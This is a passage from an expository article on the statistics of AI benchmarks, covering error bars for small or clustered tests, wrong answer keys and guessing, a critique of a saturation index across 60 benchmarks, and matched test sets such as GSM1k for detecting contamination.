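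Survey statisticians have long had a formula for how much a score's variance grows when several test items come from the same source. If each source supplies m items, and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same source, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested predictions based on this formula using GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. A score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

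Coding tasks from one repository have much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.03 for a typical system, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave as much information as 26 random ones. Even a small ρ matters when each source supplies many items. If the 500 tasks came evenly from the 12 repositories, the formula implies they would be worth about 210 independent tasks for measuring performance on Python projects in general. The real figure is lower because the distribution is uneven, with only three repositories supplying 40 or more tasks. Benchmark descriptions usually give the number of sources, so a reader can make this adjustment on release day.

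### Error bars for small benchmarks

The 1.96 in these margins comes from the normal approximation, which assumes, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), that average scores follow a bell curve. This works well with thousands of items, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using it with fewer than a few hundred.

A 15-problem maths competition shows what goes wrong. A model that solves 14 problems scores 93.3%, and the usual formula gives a range from 80.7% to 106%. If it solves all 15, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed score p and z = 1.96 runs between

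(p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n).

This gives 70% to 99% for 14 out of 15, and 80% to 100% for 15 out of 15. Some benchmarks already use it, including *CogniLoad* (2025), a set of synthetic reasoning puzzles.

The approximation can also fail in less obvious ways. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did worse. Item-by-item comparisons had the same problem, and only the Bayesian methods they tried remained reliable on small samples. Pairing reduces the number of items needed, but the simple margin for a paired difference is still too narrow on a benchmark of 30 questions.

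Uncertainty is even harder to estimate when items are clustered, because a benchmark with only two sources provides almost no information about how much sources differ. For a benchmark of 40 tasks from two repositories, Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, and the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Using ρ estimated from earlier systems' public results raised this to about 94%.

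In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend fitting an explicit statistical model that can estimate each item's difficulty and split the variation in scores by source. Leaderboards also make many comparisons at once, so some gaps will look convincing by luck. The *evalci* developers (2026), who built a software library for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

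### Wrong keys and the score ceiling

Suppose a share e of the answer keys is wrong, each item has k options, and a model has true accuracy a on sound and faulty items alike. On an item with a sound key, it scores with probability a. On an item with a wrong key, it can score only by making a mistake, which has probability 1 − a, and then picking the same wrong option as the key. If its mistakes are independent of the key and spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, that happens one time in k − 1. The expected score is therefore

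(1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/(k − 1).

With 6% wrong keys and four options, this simplifies to 2 points plus 0.92 times the true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% |
| 95% | 89.4% |
| 85% | 80.2% |
| 25% (blind guessing) | 25.0% |

A perfect model scores 94%, and the 10-point gap between the middle two rows shrinks to 9.2 points. The models stay in the same order because each model's score is the same increasing linear function of its accuracy. With four options, the order would reverse only if more than three quarters of the keys were wrong.

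This guarantee depends on the kind of errors in the answer key. The formula applies to uniform label noise, which *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) defines as a fixed error rate with every wrong label equally likely. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only this kind of noise is guaranteed to preserve the order of every pair of classifiers. Human errors are rarely uniform. For example, someone who forgets to convert to kelvin in the tank problem will enter 9.4 in the key, not a random option.

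Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, tested how much non-uniform errors matter. Their coding benchmark asks models how a program's running time or memory use grows with its input. The answer key comes from a measuring program that agrees with human experts only 82–84% of the time. They corrupted up to about 15% of the answers and rescored the models. When the corruption was random, every model's running-time score fell by about 14%, and none of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

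They also tried one-sided errors, which made programs look more efficient than they were. On the memory questions, some models lost 6.7% of their score while others gained up to 5%, and 9 of 66 pairs of models changed order. Presumably the models that gained already tended to err in that direction. In the other prediction tests, with random or one-sided errors, no more than three pairs changed order.

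Given an estimated error rate, the formula gives the ceiling needed to tell saturation from stagnation, as with SWE-bench Verified. The error rate doesn't predict contamination, but a score well above the ceiling is a warning of it, because a model can only score that high by matching wrong answer keys.

### When a model shares the key's mistakes

Suppose a model gets 92% of the correctly keyed items right and gives the keyed answer on all of the 6% with wrong keys. It scores 0.94 × 92% + 6%, or 92.5%, but its true accuracy is 86.5%, because every match with a wrong key is a wrong answer. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the key, scores 89.4%. The weaker model leads by three points, and would tie if it matched slightly under half of the wrong keys.

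If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a model can gain at most 6 points by matching them, so wrong keys can't reverse a gap of more than about 6.4 points on the items with correct keys. The top models on a leaderboard are often closer than that.

Models' mistakes tend to coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on four-option questions from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on its legal benchmark.

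Models can agree with each other without agreeing with a faulty key, though. If they all share the misconception behind the key, their scores rise about equally and their ranking stays the same. Faulty keys may even cause some of the agreement, because when two models both answer a wrongly keyed item correctly, the scoring program records them as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, and wrong keys in MMLU would produce some of that pattern.

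An answer key is more worrying when it resembles some models' answers more than others'. Kim and colleagues created such a key by using a single model's answers to the same questions. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the scores of more accurate models. An answer key that a language model wrote and nobody checked is therefore a warning sign that readers can see when a benchmark is released.

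Training can have the same effect, because a model that saw leaked items will have learned the wrong answers along with the right ones. When a test has label errors, contamination can therefore change how models rank. Something similar happens in image recognition, where training and test data often share a labelling process. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2021 study that Chambon and colleagues discuss, found that smaller models overtook larger ones on corrected labels once mislabelled images made up a larger share of the test. The larger models had learned more of the labellers' systematic mistakes.

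The answer key's error rate is a good guide to a benchmark's score ceiling, but it is not enough to judge whether the ranking is right. That also requires knowing how the errors arose and which models might share them. Neither the error rate nor the causes of the errors show whether the tasks resemble anything users care about.

### Guessing

A model that can answer a share c of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will score c + (1 − c)/k on average, where k is the number of options per question. With four options, that is 25 points plus three quarters of c, so a 10-point difference in c becomes a 7.5-point difference in scores. With ten options, it becomes a 9-point difference.

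The standard correction reverses this by turning an observed score p into (p − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4). *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applies it to current models. The correction makes scores easier to interpret, but it increases both the gaps between scores and their standard errors by a third, so it doesn't make two models easier to separate.

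Few models guess blindly, because they can often rule out an option or two, and the correction for blind guessing doesn't account for that. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured the extra credit this gives models by pooling the options from several questions about the same passage, so that models had to choose from 20 plausible options instead of four. On QuALITY, a reading benchmark, the strongest of 11 models lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24. The gap between them grew from 25 points to 46, whereas correcting for blind guessing alone would have widened it only to about 33.

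The longer list alone didn't cause the drop. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with unrelated answers instead, no text model did worse than on the original multiple-choice questions. Pooling barely changed the gap between the two best models, which went from 3.9 points to 5.0, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in the method. A multiple-choice format therefore mainly hides differences among weaker models. It can also change the order of two models with similar scores if one relies more on elimination. On the image benchmark MMMU-Pro, one model fell from fourth place to last of nine.

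We can predict that a four-option test will have a floor of 25% from guessing, inflate weak models' scores and produce ties somewhat earlier. We can't use this arithmetic to predict contamination or to judge whether choosing from a list is a fair stand-in for real work, which depends on the work.

Wrong keys and guessing both increase the number of items a benchmark needs. Here are the same two models, which know 90% and 88% of the answers, as independent samples and with mistakes that are independent of the key:

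| Benchmark | Expected scores | Gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, sound keys | 90.0% and 88.0% | 2.0 points | about 1,880 |
| Four options, sound keys | 92.5% and 91.0% | 1.5 points | about 2,580 |
| Open-ended, 6% wrong keys | 84.6% and 82.7% | 1.9 points | about 2,970 |
| Four options, 6% wrong keys | 87.1% and 85.7% | 1.4 points | about 4,740 |

Wrong answer keys increase the number of items needed here more than guessing does, even though they shrink the gap between the two models' scores less. This is because they pull both scores away from 100%, and scores near 100% vary less by chance. Comparing the models item by item would remove much of this extra variation, because both are usually marked wrong on the same faulty items.

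## Comparisons across many benchmarks: which ones saturate

The calculations for test size, wrong answer keys and guessing apply to one benchmark at a time. Testing whether small or closed-ended benchmarks saturate more often than others requires comparing many benchmarks, including ones that have not saturated.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) charted progress on 3,765 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues later studied only 60, but recorded how each was built and tested which features were associated with saturation.

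### Progress on 3,765 benchmarks up to 2022

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results, and covered computer vision and language tasks up to mid-2022. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates. To study how scores rise, the researchers needed at least five results over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks qualified. Some of these used several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves in all.

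A clustering program then grouped the curves by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, rose fairly steadily. Another 378, or 35%, rose early and then flattened, while 241 stayed flat before jumping.

A flat curve can mean that models reached the ceiling, that methods stopped improving, or that researchers lost interest and stopped submitting results. Ott and colleagues grouped all three together because nobody had worked out the ceilings of so many benchmarks. In their maps of progress, they measured each gain as a share of the total improvement to date. Suppose the record on a benchmark goes from 50% to 70%, 75% and 80%. The first gain is 67% of the improvement and the others are 17% each, so progress seems to be slowing. If a later model reaches 95%, the shares become 44%, 11%, 11% and 33%, and the benchmark now shows a late jump.

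The 241 late jumps are a reason not to write off a benchmark whose scores have stalled. However, the data end before ChatGPT came out, so the proportions may be quite different today. Ott and colleagues also analysed which attributes make a benchmark popular, while Akhtar and colleagues studied which ones make it last.

### How Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 benchmarks

The researchers read 61 model reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The reports mentioned 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers turned up two more. To stay in the study, a benchmark from the reports had to appear in at least five of them. It also had to be text-only, with public documentation, clear scoring rules and a leaderboard with enough recent results. They then added some benchmarks to fill out groups that were too small, such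 as multilingual ones.

A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, and a second person reviewed each record. Several properties describe how a benchmark was built: the number of items, the answer format, the languages, who or what wrote the items, whether the test data are public, and whether the items follow a template such as "What is the capital of ...?". Others, such as citation counts and reported flaws, only become known later.

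The researchers acknowledge that the sample consists mostly of successful benchmarks. It leaves out benchmarks that saturated so fast that few developers adopted them, and those that developers had abandoned by 2022. This matters for predictions made when a benchmark is released, because nobody knows then whether it will catch on.

The 60 benchmarks also overlap. Six are MMLU or versions of it, and three are GSM8K or translations of it. A model that does well on one version will usually do well on the others, so the sample contains less information than 60 unrelated benchmarks would. The February 2026 preprint is inconsistent about which benchmarks it covers. One list includes MBPP and VizWiz where another has GLUE and FrontierMath. VizWiz consists of questions about photographs, so the text-only rule should have excluded it.

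### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark's leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of items. They first calculate a standard error for the difference:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

This is the usual formula for two independent samples, except that √n takes the place of n. The researchers made this change so that the result wouldn't depend too strongly on test size. They then divide the gap by the standard error and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

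R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. In the study, saturation counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 above 0.9.

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, is one of the 14. Its best model scored 99.2% and its fifth best 98.2%. The two variance terms are 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256. Dividing this sum by √500 (22.4) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0338. R is therefore 0.01/0.0338 = 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.087) = 0.92, which matches the published value.

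If MATH-500 had 5,000 problems and the five models' scores were unchanged, √n would be 70.7 instead of 22.4, R² would rise from 0.087 to 0.276, and the index would drop to 0.76. At around 8,300 problems, the index would fall below 0.7 and the benchmark would no longer count as saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues report that benchmarks with more items have lower saturation, and they treat this as a finding about what makes benchmarks last. But part of the relationship comes from the formula for the saturation index, which includes the number of items. For example, if a benchmark the size of HumanEval (164 items) had an index of 0.90, one the size of DROP (about 9,600) with the same five scores would have an index of 0.45. Small tests also produce larger gaps between scores by luck, which lowers their index and partly offsets this effect when the models are about equally good. Larger tests do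 separate models better, as the formula for the standard error already implies. We can't determine from this study how much size matters beyond that, because the number of items is both the predictor and part of the outcome's formula.

The choice of √n also makes a big difference. With the ordinary standard error, which divides by n, R for MATH-500 would be 1.40 and the index would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation. The table shows the same calculation for the five benchmarks that the study works through in detail:

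| Benchmark | Items | Gap between 1st and 5th | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.01 |

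Even so, MATH-500 may be unable to separate the top models. If five equally good models took a test independently, chance alone would put their best and worst scores about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart on average. An index of 0.14 is therefore compatible with a tie. Anyone who switched to the ordinary standard error would also need new cut-offs.

The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench is a more serious problem for the published index. It counts as highly saturated even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, a gap that is hard to put down to chance. The discrepancy grows with test size. The study counts a benchmark as saturated if the gap is below 1.9 ordinary standard errors on 100 items, or below 6.0 on 10,000 items. A gap of nearly 6.0 leaves no reasonable doubt that the models differ.

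A wide margin is defensible because sampling of items isn't the only source of error. Leaderboards combine scores that different people obtained with different settings. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that repeated runs can move a score by 1 to 3 points and that different evaluation software can move it by more than 5, which is enough to obscure LiveCodeBench's 3.9-point gap. But these errors don't depend on the number of items, so replacing n with √n is an odd way to allow for them. A separate term for differences in how people ran the benchmark would be clearer.

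### Ties far below the ceiling

The index measures whether the top models are tied, but not whether they are near the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues also require in their definition of saturation. They use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that a high index can therefore reflect stagnation. The 29 benchmarks in the count have leading scores that are close together, but some still leave plenty of room for improvement.

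LiveBench's questions, for example, are updated regularly to limit contamination, and the best models scored only about 79%. It still has the highest index of the five worked cases, above MATH-500, where models are nearly perfect. The gap between first and fifth place is almost the same on both benchmarks. LiveBench's index is higher partly because scores near 79% vary more by chance than scores near 99%, so the same gap is weaker evidence of a real difference between models. For the same gap and number of items, the index falls as models approach 100%.

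In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) looked at the top scores as well as the index. He reused the data for coding, maths and question-answering benchmarks and added seven writing benchmarks. All the maths benchmarks with high saturation had near-perfect top scores. But most of the writing benchmarks had high saturation at scores well below 100%, as did Natural Questions and QuAC, two sets of questions with less clear-cut answers.

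Majumdar argues that these tasks have a lower ceiling because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When two experts disagree about which of two stories is better, no model can match both. If he is right, these benchmarks are saturated after all, and readers could predict a low ceiling from the kind of task when a benchmark is released.

The same pattern could have other causes. Wrong answer keys also lower the highest score a model can get. A leaderboard last updated in 2023 only shows what models could do then, and Akhtar and colleagues say that many leaderboards lack recent models. The index may also be too high for writing tasks, because its formula is for answers that are either right or wrong. Partial marks usually vary less, which makes the true standard error smaller and the true index lower.

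The distinction matters for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues use the first version as an example of stagnation that can end when someone finds a better approach. While scores were flat, a buyer might have concluded that the benchmark was useless for comparing models, when it would become useful once models improved. The study also names ARC-AGI as an expert-designed benchmark that hasn't saturated despite long exposure. However, it cites the 2019 original and the 2025 successor under a single entry, so it's hard to tell how long that exposure was.

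### Format, templates and language

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses. They expected public, English-only, closed-ended, templated and older or more popular benchmarks to saturate faster, and human-written ones to last longer than those written by language models. They also compared benchmarks with and without documented flaws. The results for the features with two groups were mostly negative:

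| Feature | Group sizes | Difference in saturation | Gap in rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 28 closed-ended, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference | 26 points |
| Templates | 46 without, 14 with | Not significant | 30 points |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher for English-only, which are older | 29 points |
| Test data | 52 public, 8 private | No meaningful difference | 37 points |
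| Documented flaws | 40 with, 20 without | Higher with flaws, but these are older | 27 points |

The last column, which isn't from the study, shows how far apart the two groups' saturation rates would have to be to reach 1.96 standard errors if about half of all the benchmarks saturate. Comparing the index itself, as the researchers did, may detect somewhat smaller differences, but a study of 60 benchmarks can only detect large effects.

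The comparison of answer formats is the most informative, because the groups are nearly equal in size and don't differ much in age. It is evidence against the idea that multiple-choice benchmarks are bound to saturate early. But this sample would probably not detect a modest difference that would still matter to benchmark designers, such as 55% of closed-ended benchmarks saturating compared with 40% of open-ended ones.

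Guessing mostly distorts the scores of weak models, and an index based on the five best models would miss that. So a benchmark's format could still distort scores even if it has no effect on saturation.

The result for templates is less clear. The p-value was 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if templates had no effect. With only 14 templated benchmarks, there is too little evidence to tell whether templates have an effect.

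For language, the raw difference went in the expected direction, but the multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average. Akhtar and colleagues attributed the difference to age and rejected the hypothesis. Age alone could explain the difference, but so could age and language together, and a study with 16 multilingual benchmarks can't separate the two effects well. Several of the multilingual benchmarks are also translations of English benchmarks in the sample, so they share the originals' difficulty and any errors in the questions.

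### Private test sets

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Many people recommend private test sets because models shouldn't be able to memorise questions that are kept secret. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the "myths" about what prevents saturation and comment that they have no protective effect.

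Eight private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. If four of the eight had saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 78%. Data with that much uncertainty couldn't show whether private test sets cut the saturation rate by more than half compared with public ones or make it much higher. The groups may also differ in other ways. For example, creators who hide their questions may expect heavy use, and heavy use could make a benchmark saturate sooner.

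Secrecy is still unlikely to prevent saturation altogether. A private test set prevents models from scoring well by having seen the questions, but they can still learn the skill being tested. Developers can also write practice questions in the style of a private test once they know roughly what is in it. Akhtar and colleagues offer this as the reason for their result, but it remains a guess because they didn't measure how much developers knew about each private benchmark.

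Even if private and public benchmarks saturated at the same rate, scores on the private ones could be more trustworthy, because the models would have had to solve the problems rather than recall answers from contaminated training data. Designers therefore have good reason to keep their questions private.

LiveBench uses a different safeguard, replacing questions before they spread. Its index of 0.99, with the top models tied at 79%, suggests that refreshing a benchmark isn't enough to keep their scores apart. The tie is no evidence that questions leaked, which is what replacing them is meant to prevent. LiveCodeBench also adds new problems over time and has an index of 0.77, but it is a weaker example because of the large gap between its first and fifth models.

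In their discussion, Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless recommend updating benchmarks and broadening their coverage, which may be sensible advice but doesn't come from their comparison. As examples of designs that resist saturation, they name Dynabench, which collects new adversarial questions, and BIG-Bench, which covers hundreds of tasks. Neither is among the 60 benchmarks they analysed, and they excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked adequate results.

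### Age and popularity

Age is one of the study's two main findings, along with test size, but the raw trend with age was weak. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a 12-point difference would have been well within the range of chance even if all 60 benchmarks had been in the youngest and oldest groups.

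A benchmark's age had a more consistent effect once the researchers adjusted for other features. This may be because older benchmarks tend to be larger. Larger size lowers a benchmark's index, which could hide an effect of age until the analysis adjusts for size. If so, the estimate for age depends on the estimate for size, which partly reflects how the researchers built the index.

The choice of sample may also have weakened the raw trend. Developers stop reporting a benchmark when it is no longer informative, so the old benchmarks that still appear in recent reports are likely to be the durable ones. Including the abandoned ones would probably have made the effect of age look stronger.

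The hypotheses are about how fast benchmarks saturate, but the data show only which ones had saturated by the time of the study. Suppose two benchmarks came out in 2019, and one saturated in 2020 and the other in 2025. The analysis would treat both as saturated benchmarks of the same age, even though one took six times as long to saturate. To study lifespans, researchers would need the date when each benchmark first saturated and a method that allows for those that haven't saturated yet, as medical researchers routinely do for patients still alive at the end of a trial. Akhtar and colleagues list data over continuous time as future work.

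One possible explanation for why older benchmarks have saturated more often is exposure. Over the years, developers tune their models to a benchmark, and its questions get into training data. But models also become more capable, and the creators of older benchmarks designed them to challenge weaker models. Both explanations predict the same pattern. To tell them apart, one could compare benchmarks that are equally old and equally hard but have had different amounts of use.

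Popularity is the closest thing to a measure of use in the study. After adjusting for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 (p = 0.12). For the growth in citations it was 0.13, and for the number of developer reports that mention the benchmark it was 0.05. The slides list popularity as another myth. With 60 benchmarks, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the figure for citations fell just short. Most of the benchmarks also had to appear in at least five reports to be included, so the study mainly compares popular benchmarks with very popular ones and can't show whether popularity matters in general. The results give little support to the suspicion that heavy use contributed to SWE-bench's problems, but they don't rule it out.

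Difficulty at release would be a natural predictor to add to Akhtar and colleagues' statistical model. They recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, but they don't list it among their predictors. That score is easy to find at release and directly measures how much room is left for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to aim for a starting accuracy between 0.1% and 10% for the best models, and considers a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead.

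A starting score in the recommended range doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will avoid saturation. The paper gives starting scores for only two benchmarks, 6.9% for MATH-500, which is within the range, and 38.8% for GPQA Diamond. Both had high saturation by late 2025. The paper dates MATH-500 to March 2021, but that is the release date of MATH, the larger collection from which other researchers later drew the 500 problems. The earlier date makes sense if age is meant to measure exposure, because the problems were already public, but it makes less sense if the aim is to learn how long a newly released benchmark stays useful.

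### Expert authors and documented flaws

According to the study's abstract, expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. This would be the study's most useful finding for judging a benchmark at release, because readers can usually learn from the benchmark's documentation who wrote the questions.

The paper's evidence is more tentative. Benchmark age differed significantly by type of author (p = 0.0017), and crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. The researchers say that expert benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, but that age remains a confounder. In the joint model, which adjusts for all the features together, only age and test size had consistent effects, and the paper doesn't report a reliable effect of authorship.

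The researchers set out to test a different hypothesis, that human-written benchmarks would last longer than those generated by language models or by humans and models together. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample had low saturation, though they were also recent. The researchers noticed the contrast between experts and crowdworkers during their analysis, so it needs confirmation in new data more than a predicted result would.

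Whether a benchmark counts as expert-designed or crowdsourced is partly a matter of judgement. Akhtar and colleagues cite BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, as an expert-designed benchmark that has lasted, but they also describe BIG-Bench as crowdsourced. Either label is defensible because the contributors were mostly researchers who volunteered tasks. Moving a few such benchmarks from one group to the other could change the result.

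MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are both classed as expert-curated, and both saturated. The top five published scores on GPQA Diamond range from 82.9% to 87.7%. The study lists the benchmark as having 564 items, which must be a mistake, since the Diamond set has only 198. The saturation index is 0.80 with 564 items and 0.88 with 198. Either value counts as high saturation, so the error doesn't change the benchmark's classification. But errors in the recorded number of items affect both the index and the size variable that is supposed to predict it.

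Expert authors could plausibly delay saturation by writing harder questions. If so, models' scores at release might reflect most of that benefit, and a hard benchmark written by crowdworkers could last just as long. Giving experts and crowdworkers the same writing task can test this more directly than surveying existing benchmarks.

Documented flaws can't be used for prediction when a benchmark is released, because the researchers recorded problems that came to light afterwards. The category also combines contamination, bias, wrong answers and other defects. A benchmark with errors in 10% of its answer key gets the same label as one whose questions leaked, even though key errors lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly and leaks raise scores. MATH-500 is on the list only because of contamination.

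The direction of the effect is also uncertain, and Akhtar and colleagues say they can't determine it. If auditors tend to examine benchmarks after scores stall, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, saturation leads to the discovery of flaws, and the two will be correlated even if flaws never cause saturation. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to check a random sample of items from every benchmark in the study, including those nobody has complained about, and use the resulting error rates.

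### The joint model

The last step in the study was a Bayesian regression that predicted the saturation index from nine benchmark properties: age, test size, adoption, public or private test data, answer format, templates, language, authorship and documented flaws. The model accounted for 88.4% of the variation in the index. Given one saturated and one unsaturated benchmark, it would rank them correctly about 98% of the time.

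Both figures describe the fit to the original 60 benchmarks, and the researchers report no out-of-sample test. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data. An ordinary regression using 20 columns of random numbers would explain about 34% of the variation across 60 benchmarks on average. A Bayesian model can limit this kind of overfitting, depending on its setup, and chance alone is unlikely to account for all of the 88.4%. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that most individual features had no reliable association with saturation. Some of the fit probably comes from test size, which is part of the index, and some may come from interactions between features that wouldn't recur in new data.

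Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test, although they predicted models' scores rather than benchmarks' lifespans. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a method to fill in missing scores. For each of 27 newly released models, they used only data from before its release, plus five of its own scores, to predict the rest. Because this tested the method on new models, the median error of 4.83 points is a fair guide to how it would do on the next one.

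A similar test for saturation would fit the model to benchmarks released before, say, 2022, using only information available at the time, and then predict which later ones had saturated two years after release. Versions of the same benchmark would have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model could predict whether a translated MMLU had saturated from what happened to the original. Many of the 60 benchmarks are related, so too few might be left to give a clear answer, and researchers would need to add many of the less successful benchmarks that this study left out.

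## New matched test sets and searches of training text: which benchmarks leak

Researchers test for leaks by writing new questions by a benchmark's original method and measuring how far the same models' scores drop. This estimates how the models would have scored if their training data had contained none of the original questions, which a survey of existing benchmarks can't show. The other approach is to search the training text for the original questions.

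### GSM1k, a twin for GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test set matched to GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that number of steps, without help from language models. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the stored answer, and the team removed any problem where the two answers differed. After this check and a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The team then removed 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

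Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. The last two checks are fairly weak. The timed test could have missed a difference of half a problem (about 12%), and the old models are so bad at arithmetic that their scores on the two sets had little room to differ.

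The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all releases in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of early 2024 dropped little or not at all. With sets of this size, chance can produce a gap of about 3.6 points for a model that scores 70%. The 8-point gap is well outside that range, but a single model's gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

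A leak also raises strong models' scores less, because they would have solved most of the leaked items anyway. Even with half of GSM8K leaked, a model that would have scored 95% gains at most 2.5 points. So the lack of a gap for frontier models doesn't show that their training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models could solve the problems either way. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

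To test whether memorization explained the gaps, the team measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. The rank correlation between this probability and the gap was 0.36. The abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would mean a much stronger link, but the paper's other figures fit the weaker reading. The Llemma models were a clear exception, since they assigned high probability to GSM8K's text but had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was another, with one of the largest gaps but a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic solutions, and this may have passed on GSM8K's reasoning without the wording of its problems.

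### When the new items are harder

Image recognition offers the clearest demonstration that imperfect matching can produce a gap. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

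The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model at 80% therefore fell to 68.6%, and one at 70% fell to 57.5%. Someone choosing between those two models by their old scores would still have picked the better one, even though both scores were more than 11 points higher than the models' accuracy on the new images.

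Recht and colleagues traced much of the ImageNet drop to how often crowdworkers had ticked each image when labelling it. Workers saw a grid of pictures and ticked those that belonged to a category. When the team chose new images that workers had ticked about as often as the originals, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. It fell by 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and rose by 2.1 points on the most-ticked images. All three sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by up to about 14 points between them.

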